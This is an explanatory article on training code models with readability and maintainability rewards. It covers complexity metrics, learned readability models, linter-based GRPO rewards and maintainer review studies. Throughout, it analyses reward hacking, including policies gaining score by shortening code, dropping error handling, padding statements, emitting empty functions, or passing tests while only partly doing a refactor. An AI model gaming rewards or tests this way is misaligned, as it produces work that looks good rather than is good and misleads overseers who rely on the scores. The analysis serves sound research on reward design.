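# Training code models with readability and maintainability rewards

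## Why passing tests does not make code readable, and how a quality reward enters training

Code models are language models that write and edit software. In much of their later training, a program runs the code they produce and gives a reward when the code passes its tests. Tests work well for this because they take little compute and their results are repeatable and hard to dispute. But they only check what code does when it runs, not whether a person can later understand it or change it safely. Researchers and some model developers have therefore tried adding a second training signal based on how clear the code is.

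Correctness means that code does what the task requires, and in practice people measure it by the tests the code passes. Readability is how easily a person can understand what the code does and how it does it. Maintainability is how easily someone can later correct, extend or change the code without breaking it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving model-written code, makes a similar distinction using ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for software quality. The review treats correctness as a control variable because a technique that makes code tidier but breaks it is not an improvement.

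### One function, two versions

The Python function below adds up an order. Each order line holds a price, a quantity and a flag for cancelled lines. Ten or more of an item earn a 10% discount, and tax goes on at the end. Here is a terse version:

```python
def order_total(a, t):
    r = 0
    for x in a:
        if not x[2]:
            r += x[0] * x[1] * (0.9 if x[1] >= 10 else 1)
    return r * (1 + t)
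```

And a spelled-out version:

```python
BULK_QUANTITY = 10
BULK_PRICE_FACTOR = 0.9

def order_total(order_lines, tax_rate):
    subtotal = 0
    for price, quantity, is_cancelled in order_lines:
        if is_cancelled:
            continue
        factor = BULK_PRICE_FACTOR if quantity >= BULK_QUANTITY else 1
        subtotal += price * quantity * factor
    return subtotal * (1 + tax_rate)
```

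For ten items at 2.00 with 50% tax, both versions return 27.0, and they agree on every other order made of three-part lines. A reader of the terse version has to work out that `x[2]` marks a cancelled line and that 0.9 is a discount. If the shop raises its bulk threshold to twelve, a developer edits one named constant in the spelled-out version, but in the terse version finds a bare 10 and has to guess whether other tens in the program mean the same thing.

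The spelled-out version handles some changes worse, though. If someone adds a fourth field to each order line, its loop raises an error because it unpacks exactly three values, while the terse version keeps working. Readability and maintainability usually go together, but how maintainable code is depends partly on which change comes next.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding benchmark from the company Cognition. One task asks the model to route every warning in a real C++ project through a new helper, `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line and wrote the rest straight to standard error. The program's output is the same as if every line had gone through the helper, so a test of that output passes either way. But if a maintainer later points `LOG_WARNING()` at a log file, only the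 first line of each of these warnings will go to the file, and the rest will still go to standard error.

### How a score reaches the model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word). A quality signal can influence these weights in three ways.

The simplest method is fine-tuning on selected examples. Developers score a collection of code, discard the low-scoring examples, and train the model to predict the rest token by token. The scores are used only to filter the data, so the model gets no examples marked as code to avoid.

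Preference pairs supply that contrast. Each pair consists of two pieces of code for the same task, such as the two versions of `order_total`, with a label marking which is better. Training raises the probability of the preferred code relative to the other. The best-known method, DPO (direct preference optimization), trains the policy directly this way. "Policy" is the usual name for the model being trained.

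In reinforcement learning the policy writes fresh answers throughout training and a program scores them. One step runs as follows:

1. The trainer draws a task, say "write `order_total`", along with tests that the policy does not see.
2. The policy writes several answers, perhaps eight. Random sampling makes them differ.
3. A scoring program runs the tests on each answer, computes a quality score if the trainer wants one, and combines the results into a single number, the reward.
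4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, so that the tokens of high-scoring answers become more probable and those of low-scoring answers less so.

The trainer then moves to other tasks and repeats this many times over.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm for the last of those steps, compares each answer's score with the average for its group. It makes answers that score above the average more probable and those that score below it less probable. The size of the adjustment depends on how far an answer's score is from the average, relative to how much the group's scores vary. Older methods such as PPO usually train an additional network, called a critic, to estimate the expected reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) notes that scoring within a group reduces the need for a critic.

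Suppose that tests alone set the reward and all eight answers pass. Every answer's reward equals the average, so the policy learns nothing from the step, even if some answers are more readable than others. If six pass and two fail, the six passing answers are reinforced equally, whether their code is terse or spelled out. A test-only reward therefore neither favors nor penalizes readable code, and style can drift with whatever happens to accompany passing.

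When every answer passes the tests, a small quality reward breaks the tie in favor of the spelled-out answers. But GRPO in its usual form divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so even a trivial difference in quality score can then produce a full-sized update, pushing the policy toward whatever the score measures.

### What maintainers find in code that passes

Tests don't measure readability, and most of the evidence that this matters comes from people who decide what enters a codebase. On open-source projects, these are the maintainers, who review each proposed change (a pull request) and merge it or send it back.

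In a small early test reported in its *Research Update* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI capabilities, had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large repositories. The original fixes had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the hidden, human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers read 15 submissions and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three had formatting, linting or typing problems, and two were verbose, brittle or otherwise hard to work with. METR guessed that a passing submission would still need 26 minutes of repair. Four submissions is a very small sample, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

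METR also published a human's version and the agent's version of one function, which cuts a string at the boundaries between visible characters. The agent's version is about twice as long. It includes a branch that can never execute, because the code sets a count to a list's length plus one and then immediately checks whether that count is zero. The branch is harmless at runtime, but a reader has to work out what it is for.

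In a larger study in March 2026, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 agent-written patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that grades patches by running tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR adjusted for this noise by expressing all scores as a share of the human rate. After the adjustment, the maintainers' merge rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points before it. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

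It is less clear how much of that gap is about readability. Reviewers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch did not solve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor (for example, it was verbose or ignored the project's standards). Some of the gap therefore comes from incorrect behavior that the tests missed. But quality accounted for much of the difference between models. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models, and described the step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as mostly an improvement in code quality. The agents also had a single attempt with no feedback, unlike human contributors, and METR did not conclude that models are incapable of passing review.

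Tests can also reject valid code. OpenAI has pointed out that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change. This seems to matter little in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failing patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in METR's study, and models have improved much since. Kadam reports that by September 2026 the leading system scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified, so that benchmark can hardly rank strong models now. Scores are much lower in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), where maintainers write the grading criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. The gap between 97% and 45.5% is not the share of working code that people cannot read, because FrontierCode's tasks are also harder,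 and a patch gets zero if it fails any "blocking" criterion, many of which concern behavior.

Merge decisions on live projects are poor evidence of code quality because many pull requests are rejected for other reasons. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes, 41% of agents' pull requests were merged, compared with 80% of people's. But when *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classified 600 rejected agent pull requests, only 22% had failed because of the code. Reviewers had abandoned 38%, and another 31% had failed for reasons such as duplicating existing work. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) likewise ranks relevance above poor implementation as a reason for rejecting agents' fixes.

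### What static analyzers find

Static analyzers examine code without running it and can cover far more of it than any panel of reviewers. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran such tools on about 302,600 commits (saved changes) by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 public repositories. They compared each changed file before and after the commit and attributed new issues to the assistant if they were on lines the assistant had touched. They found 484,366 issues, and 89.3% were code smells, which are patterns that make code harder to understand or change without necessarily breaking it. The most common was the overly broad exception handler, which can hide errors. Of the issues the researchers could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the code.

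The great majority of commits added no issues, so these totals sound worse than they are. The share that added any ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, and those commits averaged more than 17 issues each. The assistants also removed slightly more smells than they introduced, 439,817 against 432,748. In a hand-checked sample, about 86% of the flagged issues were real.

The study has no matching set of human commits, so it cannot show that models write worse code than people. Other comparisons have mixed results. Kadam cites a result from SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code in 473 open-source Python repositories. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compared performance-related pull requests and found no significant difference between agents and people in code length,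 average complexity or number of functions, though agents produced more extreme cases. The safest reading is that passing code varies widely in quality, and that a reward based only on tests does not discourage poor code that passes.

### Why the reader still matters

At the leading AI laboratories, models now write most of the code, and engineers increasingly direct and review it. The engineers' understanding is one of the main checks on that code before a company runs it, but the volume is hard to review thoroughly. Liu and colleagues doubt that people can review everything at the pace of one Anthropic compiler project, in which Claude made 3,957 commits and added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* quotes a maintainer who answered an agent's pull request with "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". If code took half as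 long to understand, the same reviewers could check about twice as much of it.

Models may soon maintain code as well as write it, but a person who must approve a change will still have to understand it. Readability would therefore matter even if models did not need the documentation and tidy structure that people rely on. METR raised that possibility in 2025 but thought it somewhat unlikely, since such qualities seem useful to anyone working on a large project.

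### The available signals

Trainers have five main ways to turn readability or maintainability into a number:

- Readability scores use a fixed formula, or a model fitted to people's ratings, to grade code on features such as line length, nesting and naming.
- Linters, which check code against a list of style and error rules, and other static analyzers report issues that a trainer can count and subtract from the reward.
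- Reward models learn from preference pairs to give a single piece of code a score.
- Judges are general language models that grade code on request, usually against a rubric, meaning a written list of criteria.
- Weaker models can stand in for a human reader, with the score depending on how well they explain, use or modify the code.

Masud and colleagues distinguish deterministic tools, which give the same code the same score every time, from learned evaluators, whose scores depend on the underlying model and may drift as it changes. For code that can run, they recommend keeping tests as the main reward and, where possible, giving credit for secondary qualities only once the tests pass, a rule known as a correctness gate.

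None of the five signals directly measures how well a developer understands the code. If someone renamed `a` to `order_line_collection` in the terse `order_total` and put a comment above every line restating it in English, a score that counts comments and descriptive names would go up, but the reader would still not know what `x[2]` holds. Each signal should therefore be judged by whether training on it produces code that developers understand sooner and change more safely, or only code with more of the features it scores. Most research has not been designed to detect this difference. Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, only 70 measured any aspect of quality other than the one they set out to improve.

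## Readability scores: complexity formulas and models trained on human ratings

The quality rewards that take the least compute are scores calculated directly from the text of the code. In the 1970s Thomas McCabe and Maurice Halstead proposed formulas for program complexity, and since about 2009 researchers have fitted statistical models to people's ratings of code. Either kind of score can be computed for every answer a policy generates during training. A higher score is harder to interpret than to compute, because many of these scores depend heavily on code length.

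### Three complexity formulas

Cyclomatic complexity (McCabe, 1976) is the number of independent paths through a function. It is computed from a graph whose nodes are stretches of code and whose edges are the possible jumps between them. The formula is E − N + 2P, where E is the number of edges, N the number of nodes, and P the number of separate pieces of the graph (1 for a single function). *Breakpoint* (2025), a benchmark for code agents, uses the common shortcut of one plus the number of decision points (conditionals, loops and exception handlers).

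SonarSource, which makes the static analyzer SonarQube, introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 to measure how hard code is to understand. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, summarize it in three rules. Shorthand that condenses several statements into one adds nothing to the score. Each break in the linear flow, such as a loop, a conditional or a recursive call, adds 1. Nested control structures add 1 more for each level of nesting, so an `if` inside a loop adds 2 and a further structure inside that `if` adds 3. A `switch` adds only 1 however many cases it has, whereas cyclomatic complexity counts each case separately.

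The Maintainability Index combines several measures. *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) gives the formula as:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 CC − 16.2 ln LOC

CC is cyclomatic complexity and LOC is the number of lines of code. V is Halstead's volume, which is the total number of operators and operands in the code multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of different ones. A higher index is supposed to mean the code is easier to maintain.

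### The scores for `order_total`

In the counts below, keywords, symbols and punctuation are operators, and names and literal values are operands. The terse version of `order_total`, with its `x[2]` and bare 0.9, has 55 tokens, 28 of them distinct. The spelled-out rewrite, including its two named constants, has 54 tokens, 30 of them distinct.

| | Terse | Spelled-out |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code (without blanks) | 6 | 10 |
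| Halstead volume | 264 | 265 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4 | 4 |
| Cognitive complexity | 6 | 5 |
| Maintainability Index | 112.1 | 103.8 |

Cyclomatic complexity is the same because both versions contain one loop and two conditionals. Cognitive complexity falls by 1 because the discount is no longer inside the check for cancelled lines. The Maintainability Index is 171 − 29.0 − 0.9 − 29.0 = 112.1 for the terse version and 171 − 29.0 − 0.9 − 37.3 = 103.8 for the rewrite, so it ranks the terse version higher. Almost all of the difference comes from the line count. None of the three scores depends on what the names mean.

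Someone could also squeeze the function into two lines:

```python
def order_total(a, t):
    return (1 + t) * sum(x[0] * x[1] * (0.9 if x[1] >= 10 else 1) for x in a if not x[2])
```

This version computes the same totals and has the highest index of the three, 130.5, but few people would find it the easiest to read.

The reason is the formula's last term, which subtracts 16.2 ln LOC. If the line count halves and nothing else changes, that term shrinks by 16.2 × ln 2, so the index rises by about 11.2 points. The gain is the same whether the function started with 200 lines or 20, and whether the shorter version is clearer or more cryptic. Removing a decision point adds only 0.23 points, so a policy would have to remove about 49 of them to gain as much. Some tools multiply the index by 100/171 to rescale it to 0–100, which makes the gain from halving about 6.6 points.

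### How much of a complexity score is just length

The same effect appears in real code. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared 787,562 pairs of functions in Python, Java and C. Each pair matched a function a person wrote for an open-source project with counterparts that models wrote from its documentation. The models' functions were about half as long and scored higher on the Maintainability Index in all three languages. In Python, the models averaged 68.5 and people averaged 60.6 on the 0-to-100 scale. Putting the average lengths, volumes and complexities into the formula predicts a gap of about 9 points, slightly more than the actual 7.9, so those three differences could account for the whole gap. Improta and colleagues also don't interpret the higher scores as an advantage for the models.

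One explanation for the models' shorter functions is that they left out error handling, edge cases and parameter checks. A policy rewarded on the index could raise its score by dropping the same things, and the tests might not detect the omissions. The main comparison used older models, including DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. Current models may not leave out as much, but doing so could still raise their score because the index is calculated the same way.

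Improta and colleagues also checked whether the scores predict defects reported by static analyzers. In human-written Java, the number of defects had a correlation of 0.49 with cyclomatic complexity and −0.51 with the Maintainability Index. But longer functions have more room for defects. When the researchers adjusted for length, in effect comparing functions of similar size, the correlations shrank to 0.13 and −0.01. A few stronger links remained in particular languages and models, some of them because of how a single analyzer rule works. Much of the scores' apparent ability to predict defects therefore comes from function length. This doesn't show that complexity is irrelevant to readers, because analyzer findings are not readability ratings.

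*Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) similarly reports that 42 of 52 candidate metrics gave no information beyond code size in programs that call language models. The 2022 study of Java method size found that keeping methods within 24 lines also mostly kept cyclomatic complexity, a readability score and the Maintainability Index at acceptable levels. A trainer who rewards one of these scores may largely be rewarding short functions.

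### Models fitted to people's ratings

To build a learned readability model, researchers ask people to rate the readability of code snippets, usually on a scale from 1 to 5, and average the ratings for each snippet. They then turn each snippet into a list of numbers, called features, and fit a statistical model that predicts the average rating from the features. The fitted model can score new code without human raters.

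Raymond Buse and Westley Weimer built the first well-known model from 100 Java snippets rated by 120 computer science students. It used 25 features of structure, wording and layout to sort snippets into readable and unreadable with 80% accuracy. In 2011 Daryl Posnett and colleagues reanalyzed the same ratings and did slightly better with three features: line count, Halstead volume and the entropy of the tokens, a measure of how varied they are. In 2012 Jonathan Dorn collected ratings from over 5,000 people for 360 snippets in Java, Python and CUDA, and added features of visual layout and alignment. Simone Scalabrino and colleagues then added features based on the words used in names and comments. Their 2018 model has 104 features, and they collected new ratings for it from nine students who read 200 Java methods. In 2022 Qing Mi and colleagues replaced hand-picked features with a neural network.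 By then, reported accuracy had risen to about 85%.

Those figures measure how well the models fit ratings of human-written code. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2024) tested whether the later four models could guide the training of code models. They had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo write 120 short Java programs. To give raters a common idea of readability, they first interviewed 15 developers and identified 12 aspects of it, such as nesting, naming and unexplained numbers. Then 390 programmers scored the programs on these aspects and said whether each program was readable.

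The scores agreed poorly with the human ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Scalabrino's model reached 0.325, and the other three were between −0.04 and 0.03. Sergeyuk and colleagues concluded that those three were not very suitable as a training objective. The estimates are rough because only 16 programs were unreadable to most raters, and the raters often disagreed.

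The test may also be too harsh on Posnett's model, which called 118 of the 120 programs readable, so its yes-or-no answers could hardly agree with any other measure. GRPO depends more on how a model ranks programs, and a model with a badly placed cutoff can still rank them reasonably well.

### *Back to the Future*

In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) scored all of these models by how well they rank code. They also built a new model, BTTF, which uses language models to measure properties of code instead of asking them to grade it. BTTF has 11 features. Four are traditional, such as the length of the longest line and the number of operators per line. Two use embeddings, which represent pieces of code as points in space, to measure how scattered the ideas in the code are. The other five use a small language model to measure how hard parts of the code are to predict from what comes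 before. These five are based on surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A vague or misleading name has higher surprisal than one that fits its context.

A linear regression combines the features, so readers can see how much each one raised or lowered a score. All 11 have negative weights, so more operators per line or more surprising names always lower the score.

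Wang and Barr assembled six sets of human ratings covering 1,100 pieces of code. The sets include the ratings that Buse and Weimer, Dorn, and Scalabrino collected, and 119 of the AI-generated Java programs that Sergeyuk and colleagues tested. Wang and Barr also took 200 classes from well-maintained projects such as Django and Apache Kafka and made 13 kinds of edit that should hurt readability. The edits included deleting comments, shortening or scrambling names, writing numbers in hexadecimal, squashing the layout, and inserting dead or unrelated code. A model passes on an edited class if it scores the class lower than the original.

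| Model | Average correlation with ratings, six sets | Correlation on AI-generated Java | Java edits that lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posnett | 0.53 | 0.32 | 33.5% |
| Dorn | 0.42 | −0.05 | 79.8% |
| Scalabrino | 0.49 | 0.34 | 61.4% |
| Mi | 0.28 | −0.15 | 41.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, asked for a grade | 0.54 | 0.60 | 95.5% |
| BTTF | 0.64 | 0.54 | 93.8% |

These are rank correlations, and BTTF's come from versions fitted without the set being tested. BTTF has the best average, though some other model beats it on five of the six sets. Posnett's three features from 2011 come close to GPT-6.1 Sol on average. Counting statements gives a correlation of −0.36, so length alone partly predicts the ratings (raters tend to dislike longer code).

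Readability models have weaknesses that their average results don't show. When Wang and Barr shortened or scrambled names in Java, Scalabrino's score fell only 23.7% of the time, even though that model has features for the wording of names. Used as a reward, it would often fail to penalize a policy that drifted toward bad names. A well-known function for finding the day of the week stores its month offsets in a string. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest possible mark, but four established models placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles.

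BTTF handles both cases much better, but there are two reservations about using it as a reward. First, Wang and Barr chose the 11 features using all six sets of ratings, so the correlations are probably slightly too high. The edits come from separate code and avoid this problem. Second, the edits only test whether the score drops when code gets worse, not whether a policy could raise the score without helping a reader. Breaking a dense expression across several lines lowers the number of operators per line and usually shortens the longest line, even if the expression is just as hard to follow. Inserting unrelated code seems unlikely to raise the score, since it lowered BTTF's score in over 96% of cases in both Java and Python.

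### Looking readable, being understood and being easy to change

The table above covers only ratings, which record how readable code looks to someone. To find out whether people understand code, researchers have to ask them questions about it or have them predict its output, and record their answers and time. Ease of change needs a separate test, in which people modify the code and researchers check what broke. A score can track one of these three without tracking the others, though studies often treat them as the same thing.

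The best evidence on understanding concerns cognitive complexity. Muñoz Barón and colleagues pooled ten earlier studies with about 24,000 human evaluations of 427 code snippets. Snippets with higher cognitive complexity tended to take longer to understand (a correlation of 0.54) and to get worse ratings (−0.29). The correlation between cognitive complexity and the share of correct answers was only −0.13, and it ranged from −0.52 to 0.57 across the individual studies. The researchers suggest that people make up for difficult code by spending longer on it.

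Those numbers are encouraging for a formula with three rules, but the correlations with time do not adjust for length, and longer snippets take longer to read whatever their structure. The snippets were also small, and in six of the ten studies all the participants were students. SonarSource's own early check was weaker evidence. It counted developers as accepting the metric if they fixed the code it flagged, which they did in 77% of cases across 22 open-source projects. That measures how developers respond to a warning more than how well they understand code.

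Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 metrics, including line count, cyclomatic complexity, comment readability and the developer's own experience, against how well professional developers understood 50 pieces of code. None of the metrics captured understanding well. In Muñoz Barón and colleagues' summary of the results, only one metric had even a weak correlation with time, at 0.11, and the strongest correlation with ratings was −0.13. A larger sample produced the same result. Another team later reanalyzed the data by combining several metrics and found a small but significant link, so the metrics have some value, but they are far from replacing a human reader.

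How well complexity metrics track understanding also depends on how understanding is measured. In a study of a first-year programming exam, cyclomatic complexity and nesting correlated with how well students traced code by hand to find its output, but not significantly with how well they explained in plain English what the code did. A developer reviewing a model's patch needs both skills, but probably needs the ability to explain code more.

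Less evidence exists on whether these scores predict how easily code can be changed, and it is mostly discouraging. In one experiment, researchers found no correlation between software metrics and graduate students' speed or success on maintenance tasks. Kadam describes a more direct test in MaintainCoder, a 2025–26 line of work on maintainable code generation, which changed the requirements after the code was written. Pipelines of cooperating models had scored high on the Maintainability Index, but their code lost correctness once the requirements changed. The index and cyclomatic complexity also moved in opposite directions, so training on both would have given the policy conflicting rewards.

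### When these scores enter a training reward

Trainers seem to have used these scores only in adapted form or as part of a larger reward. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025), excessive cyclomatic complexity is one of many findings that lower the reward. People preferred the resulting code in a blind comparison, but the experiment cannot show whether the complexity check helped, or how much.

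*Decomposer* (2026) trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, with a readability reward equal to the share of 12 yes-or-no criteria that a program meets. Five of the criteria cover general readability, such as formatting and comments, and draw partly on the work of Buse and Weimer and of Scalabrino and colleagues. A language model judges whether a program meets each criterion, instead of the readability models from that earlier work. D-LiFT, a system for decompiled code (source code reconstructed from a compiled program), uses a multi-part score to guide reinforcement learning. According to *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026), D-LiFT improves readability while preserving accuracy.

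The Maintainability Index would make a poor reward on its own because it can rate code that does nothing above code that works. If the body of `order_total` is just `pass`, the function scores 142.1, higher than any working version above. Kadam's review found that policies trained only on analyzer-based quality rewards produced empty or trivial code, and that the methods that avoided this also rewarded correctness.

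Rewarding correctness rules out the empty function, but when every answer passes and the index breaks the tie, the two-line version still beats both the terse and the spelled-out ones. A learned model such as BTTF should be less prone to this failure because it penalizes long lines and dense operators. Wang and Barr suggest using it in the later training of language models but did not train a policy on it, so it is unknown how well its scores would agree with human ratings once a policy was trained to maximize them.

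## Rewards from linters and static analyzers

Linters and other static analyzers report specific problems, such as an unused import on line 1 or a function on line 4 without type annotations, while a readability score grades a piece of code as a whole. The tools are fast, and many developers already follow their advice. But training on their reports requires a formula that turns a list of findings into a single number, and that formula largely determines what the model learns.

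### From source code to a reward

Robeyns and Aitchison built a Python library called `codequal_analyzer` for this purpose. They started from a list of code weaknesses that the Consortium for Information & Software Quality, an industry standards group, publishes. The list is in ordinary language and has no official software to check it, so they combined existing tools and wrote their own checks for the gaps:

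- Radon and Xenon measure cyclomatic complexity and report functions with too much of it.
- Vulture finds dead code, meaning imports, variables, functions and classes that nothing uses.
- Pylint reports poor names, missing docstrings (short descriptions at the top of a function or file), and functions with too many arguments, branches or return statements.
- Mypy checks types and reports missing or inconsistent annotations.
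- Bandit looks for security problems such as weak hash functions and unsafe calls to other programs.
- The library's own checks cover overly broad exception handlers, loops with no exit, slow ways of building strings, and packages with known vulnerabilities, among other things.

During training, each answer goes through these steps:

1. The library runs all the analyzers on the code in parallel, which takes well under a second.
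2. Each finding gets one of five severities, from "info" to "critical".
3. The library adds up the findings, weighted by severity, to get a total W.
4. The quality score is 1/(1 + W), so code with no findings scores 1 and the score falls toward 0 as findings accumulate.
5. The trainer combines three scores between 0 and 1. Half of the reward is the quality score, 30% is the share of hidden tests the answer passes, and 20% is for putting the code in one well-formed block.
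6. GRPO uses the combined reward to update the policy.

In symbols, W = 0.5 × info + 1 × low + 2.5 × medium + 5 × high + 10 × critical, where each word stands for the number of findings at that severity. Robeyns and Aitchison chose the weights to reflect the relative importance of the problems and did not fit them to human ratings. A single finding has these effects:

| Severity of the only finding | Weight | Quality score |
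|---|---|---|
| Info | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Low | 1 | 0.500 |
| Medium | 2.5 | 0.286 |
| High | 5 | 0.167 |
| Critical | 10 | 0.091 |

The score covers security, performance and reliability as well as maintainability. A policy can therefore raise it by writing safer or faster code that is no easier to read.

### What the formula pays for

Removing the last low-severity finding from an answer raises its quality score from 0.5 to 1. Going from ten such findings to nine raises the score from 1/11 to 1/10, a gain of only 0.009. In general, removing one low-severity finding raises the score by 1/(W(W + 1)), where W is the total before the removal, so the gain shrinks roughly with the square of the number of problems.

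This score strongly rewards a model for making nearly clean code perfectly clean, but gives it little reward for improving messy code that will stay messy. The reward for other fixes can also be small when a task makes just one finding unavoidable. If that finding is critical, fixing a low-severity problem elsewhere in the code raises the score by less than 0.008.

GRPO, however, scales rewards within each group. If eight answers pass the same tests and have nine to eleven low-severity findings each, even the tiny differences between their rewards produce full-sized updates. But passing one more test out of ten adds 0.03 to the reward, over six times as much as going from ten findings to nine, so any difference in test results will outweigh these differences in quality. If one of the eight answers has no findings, its reward is so much higher that the other seven rewards are almost identical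 after scaling.

The formula also favors short code because W is a total count of findings, not a rate per line, and each extra line can add more. Robeyns and Aitchison report that their quality-trained model wrote shorter code on average than the control, which they consider an advantage because shorter output costs less to generate.

Neither the terse version of `order_total`, with its unexplained `x[2]`, nor the spelled-out version, with its named constants, has a docstring or type annotations. Suppose the analyzers report only these two omissions, both as low-severity findings. Both versions then have W = 2 and a quality score of 0.33. Adding `"""Order total."""` and three type annotations to the terse version raises its quality score to 1 and its reward by 0.33, although a reader still has to work out what `x[2]` means. That increase is larger than the 0.30 it would gain by going from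 failing every test to passing them all.

With these weights, an answer that passes every test but has two low-severity findings scores 0.67, while an answer that fails every test but has no findings scores 0.70. Whether a policy learns to produce clean but wrong answers depends on how hard the tests are for it. A capable model can usually earn both parts of the reward, but a weak model may raise its reward more easily by cleaning up code than by making it work.

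### Training three small models

Robeyns and Aitchison trained three open models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with this reward, and a control version of each without the quality part. They found the standard benchmarks too simple, since short algorithm puzzles give a model little chance to mishandle passwords or errors. So they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 200 Python tasks, each with a problem statement, a poor first solution to improve, an ideal solution and tests.

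The results on held-out tasks were as follows:

| Model | Quality, control | Quality, quality-trained | Correctness, control | Correctness, quality-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

The quality score rose for all three models, as expected when training rewards it directly. Correctness rose for Qwen, barely changed for Llama and fell by 29% for OLMo, the smallest and weakest model. The paper's conclusion nevertheless reports an improvement in quality "without any degradation in the functional correctness" of the code, which is true only for Qwen and Llama. The table gives no margins of error, so both OLMo's loss and Qwen's gain could be partly noise.

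OLMo's result is what we would expect from the reward weights for a weak model. Its quality score rose by 0.073, which adds 0.037 to the reward, and its correctness fell by 0.088, which subtracts 0.026. Together, these changes raise the reward slightly, even though OLMo solves fewer problems.

To check for reward hacking, Robeyns and Aitchison showed expert annotators pairs of solutions to the same task, one from the quality-trained Qwen and one from the control, without saying which was which. The annotators judged the quality-trained model's code to be of higher quality in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This is the strongest evidence for any reward in this section because the judgments come from people rather than from the analyzers used in training.

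The reasons for the annotators' preferences are less clear. The quality-trained Qwen was also more often correct, and the paper describes no attempt to limit the comparison to working code. In one published pair of snippets, the task is to count how many pairs of numbers in a list are out of order. The control's code sorts the list first, so it always counts zero, and the quality-trained code does not make this mistake. An annotator who noticed the bug would prefer the quality-trained code however readable it was.

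Annotators also judged code by looking at it, without explaining it, predicting its output or changing it. Type hints and tidy imports are visible at a glance, and those are exactly the features that raise the reward.

The published examples show both real and superficial improvements. In one, both models write a function that sums the list items whose positions are Fibonacci numbers. The control model's version imports a module it never uses and catches an error that cannot occur. The quality-trained model's version has neither flaw and is easier to read, but it adds a special case for an empty list, which the rest of the function would have handled anyway.

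In the out-of-order example, the quality-trained code computes a hash of the data and never uses it. It also has two loops with identical bodies, one for each half of the list, where a single loop would do. Another quality-trained function is annotated as returning an integer but returns the string "Overflow" when the result is too large. A wrong annotation like this is worse for a reader than no annotation. Mypy can detect the mismatch and Vulture can detect the unused hash, so the reward could have penalized both flaws, but training had not removed them. None of the checks the paper lists would detect the repeated loop.

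Some of the gain may also be specific to the tasks. The poor first solutions contain obviously useless code, and a model can score well by deleting it. One solution, for example, opens a log file it never closes and hashes category names for no reason. Developers who ask a model for new code need it to avoid adding such things, which is a related but slightly different skill.

### Pylint's own score

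Pylint combines its findings into a score out of 10, which a trainer can use directly as a reward. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) divided this score by 10 and gave it only to code that Python could parse. They fixed the Pylint version and rule set so that the same code would earn the same reward throughout training.

By default, Pylint computes its score as 10 − 10 × (5E + W + R + C)/S, with a minimum of zero. E, W, R and C are the numbers of errors, warnings, refactoring suggestions and style ("convention") findings, and S is the number of statements. W is a simple count here, unlike the weighted total in `codequal_analyzer`. Dividing by S makes the score depend on findings per statement.

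This reverses the effect of length. If Pylint reports only a missing file docstring and a missing function docstring in each version, the terse `order_total` gets 6.7 with six statements and the spelled-out version gets 8.0 with ten. The two-line version, which had the highest Maintainability Index of the three, gets zero. Pylint's ranking is closer to how most readers would rank them, but only because the spelled-out version spreads the same findings over more statements. A policy could raise its score the same way by padding its code with harmless statements.

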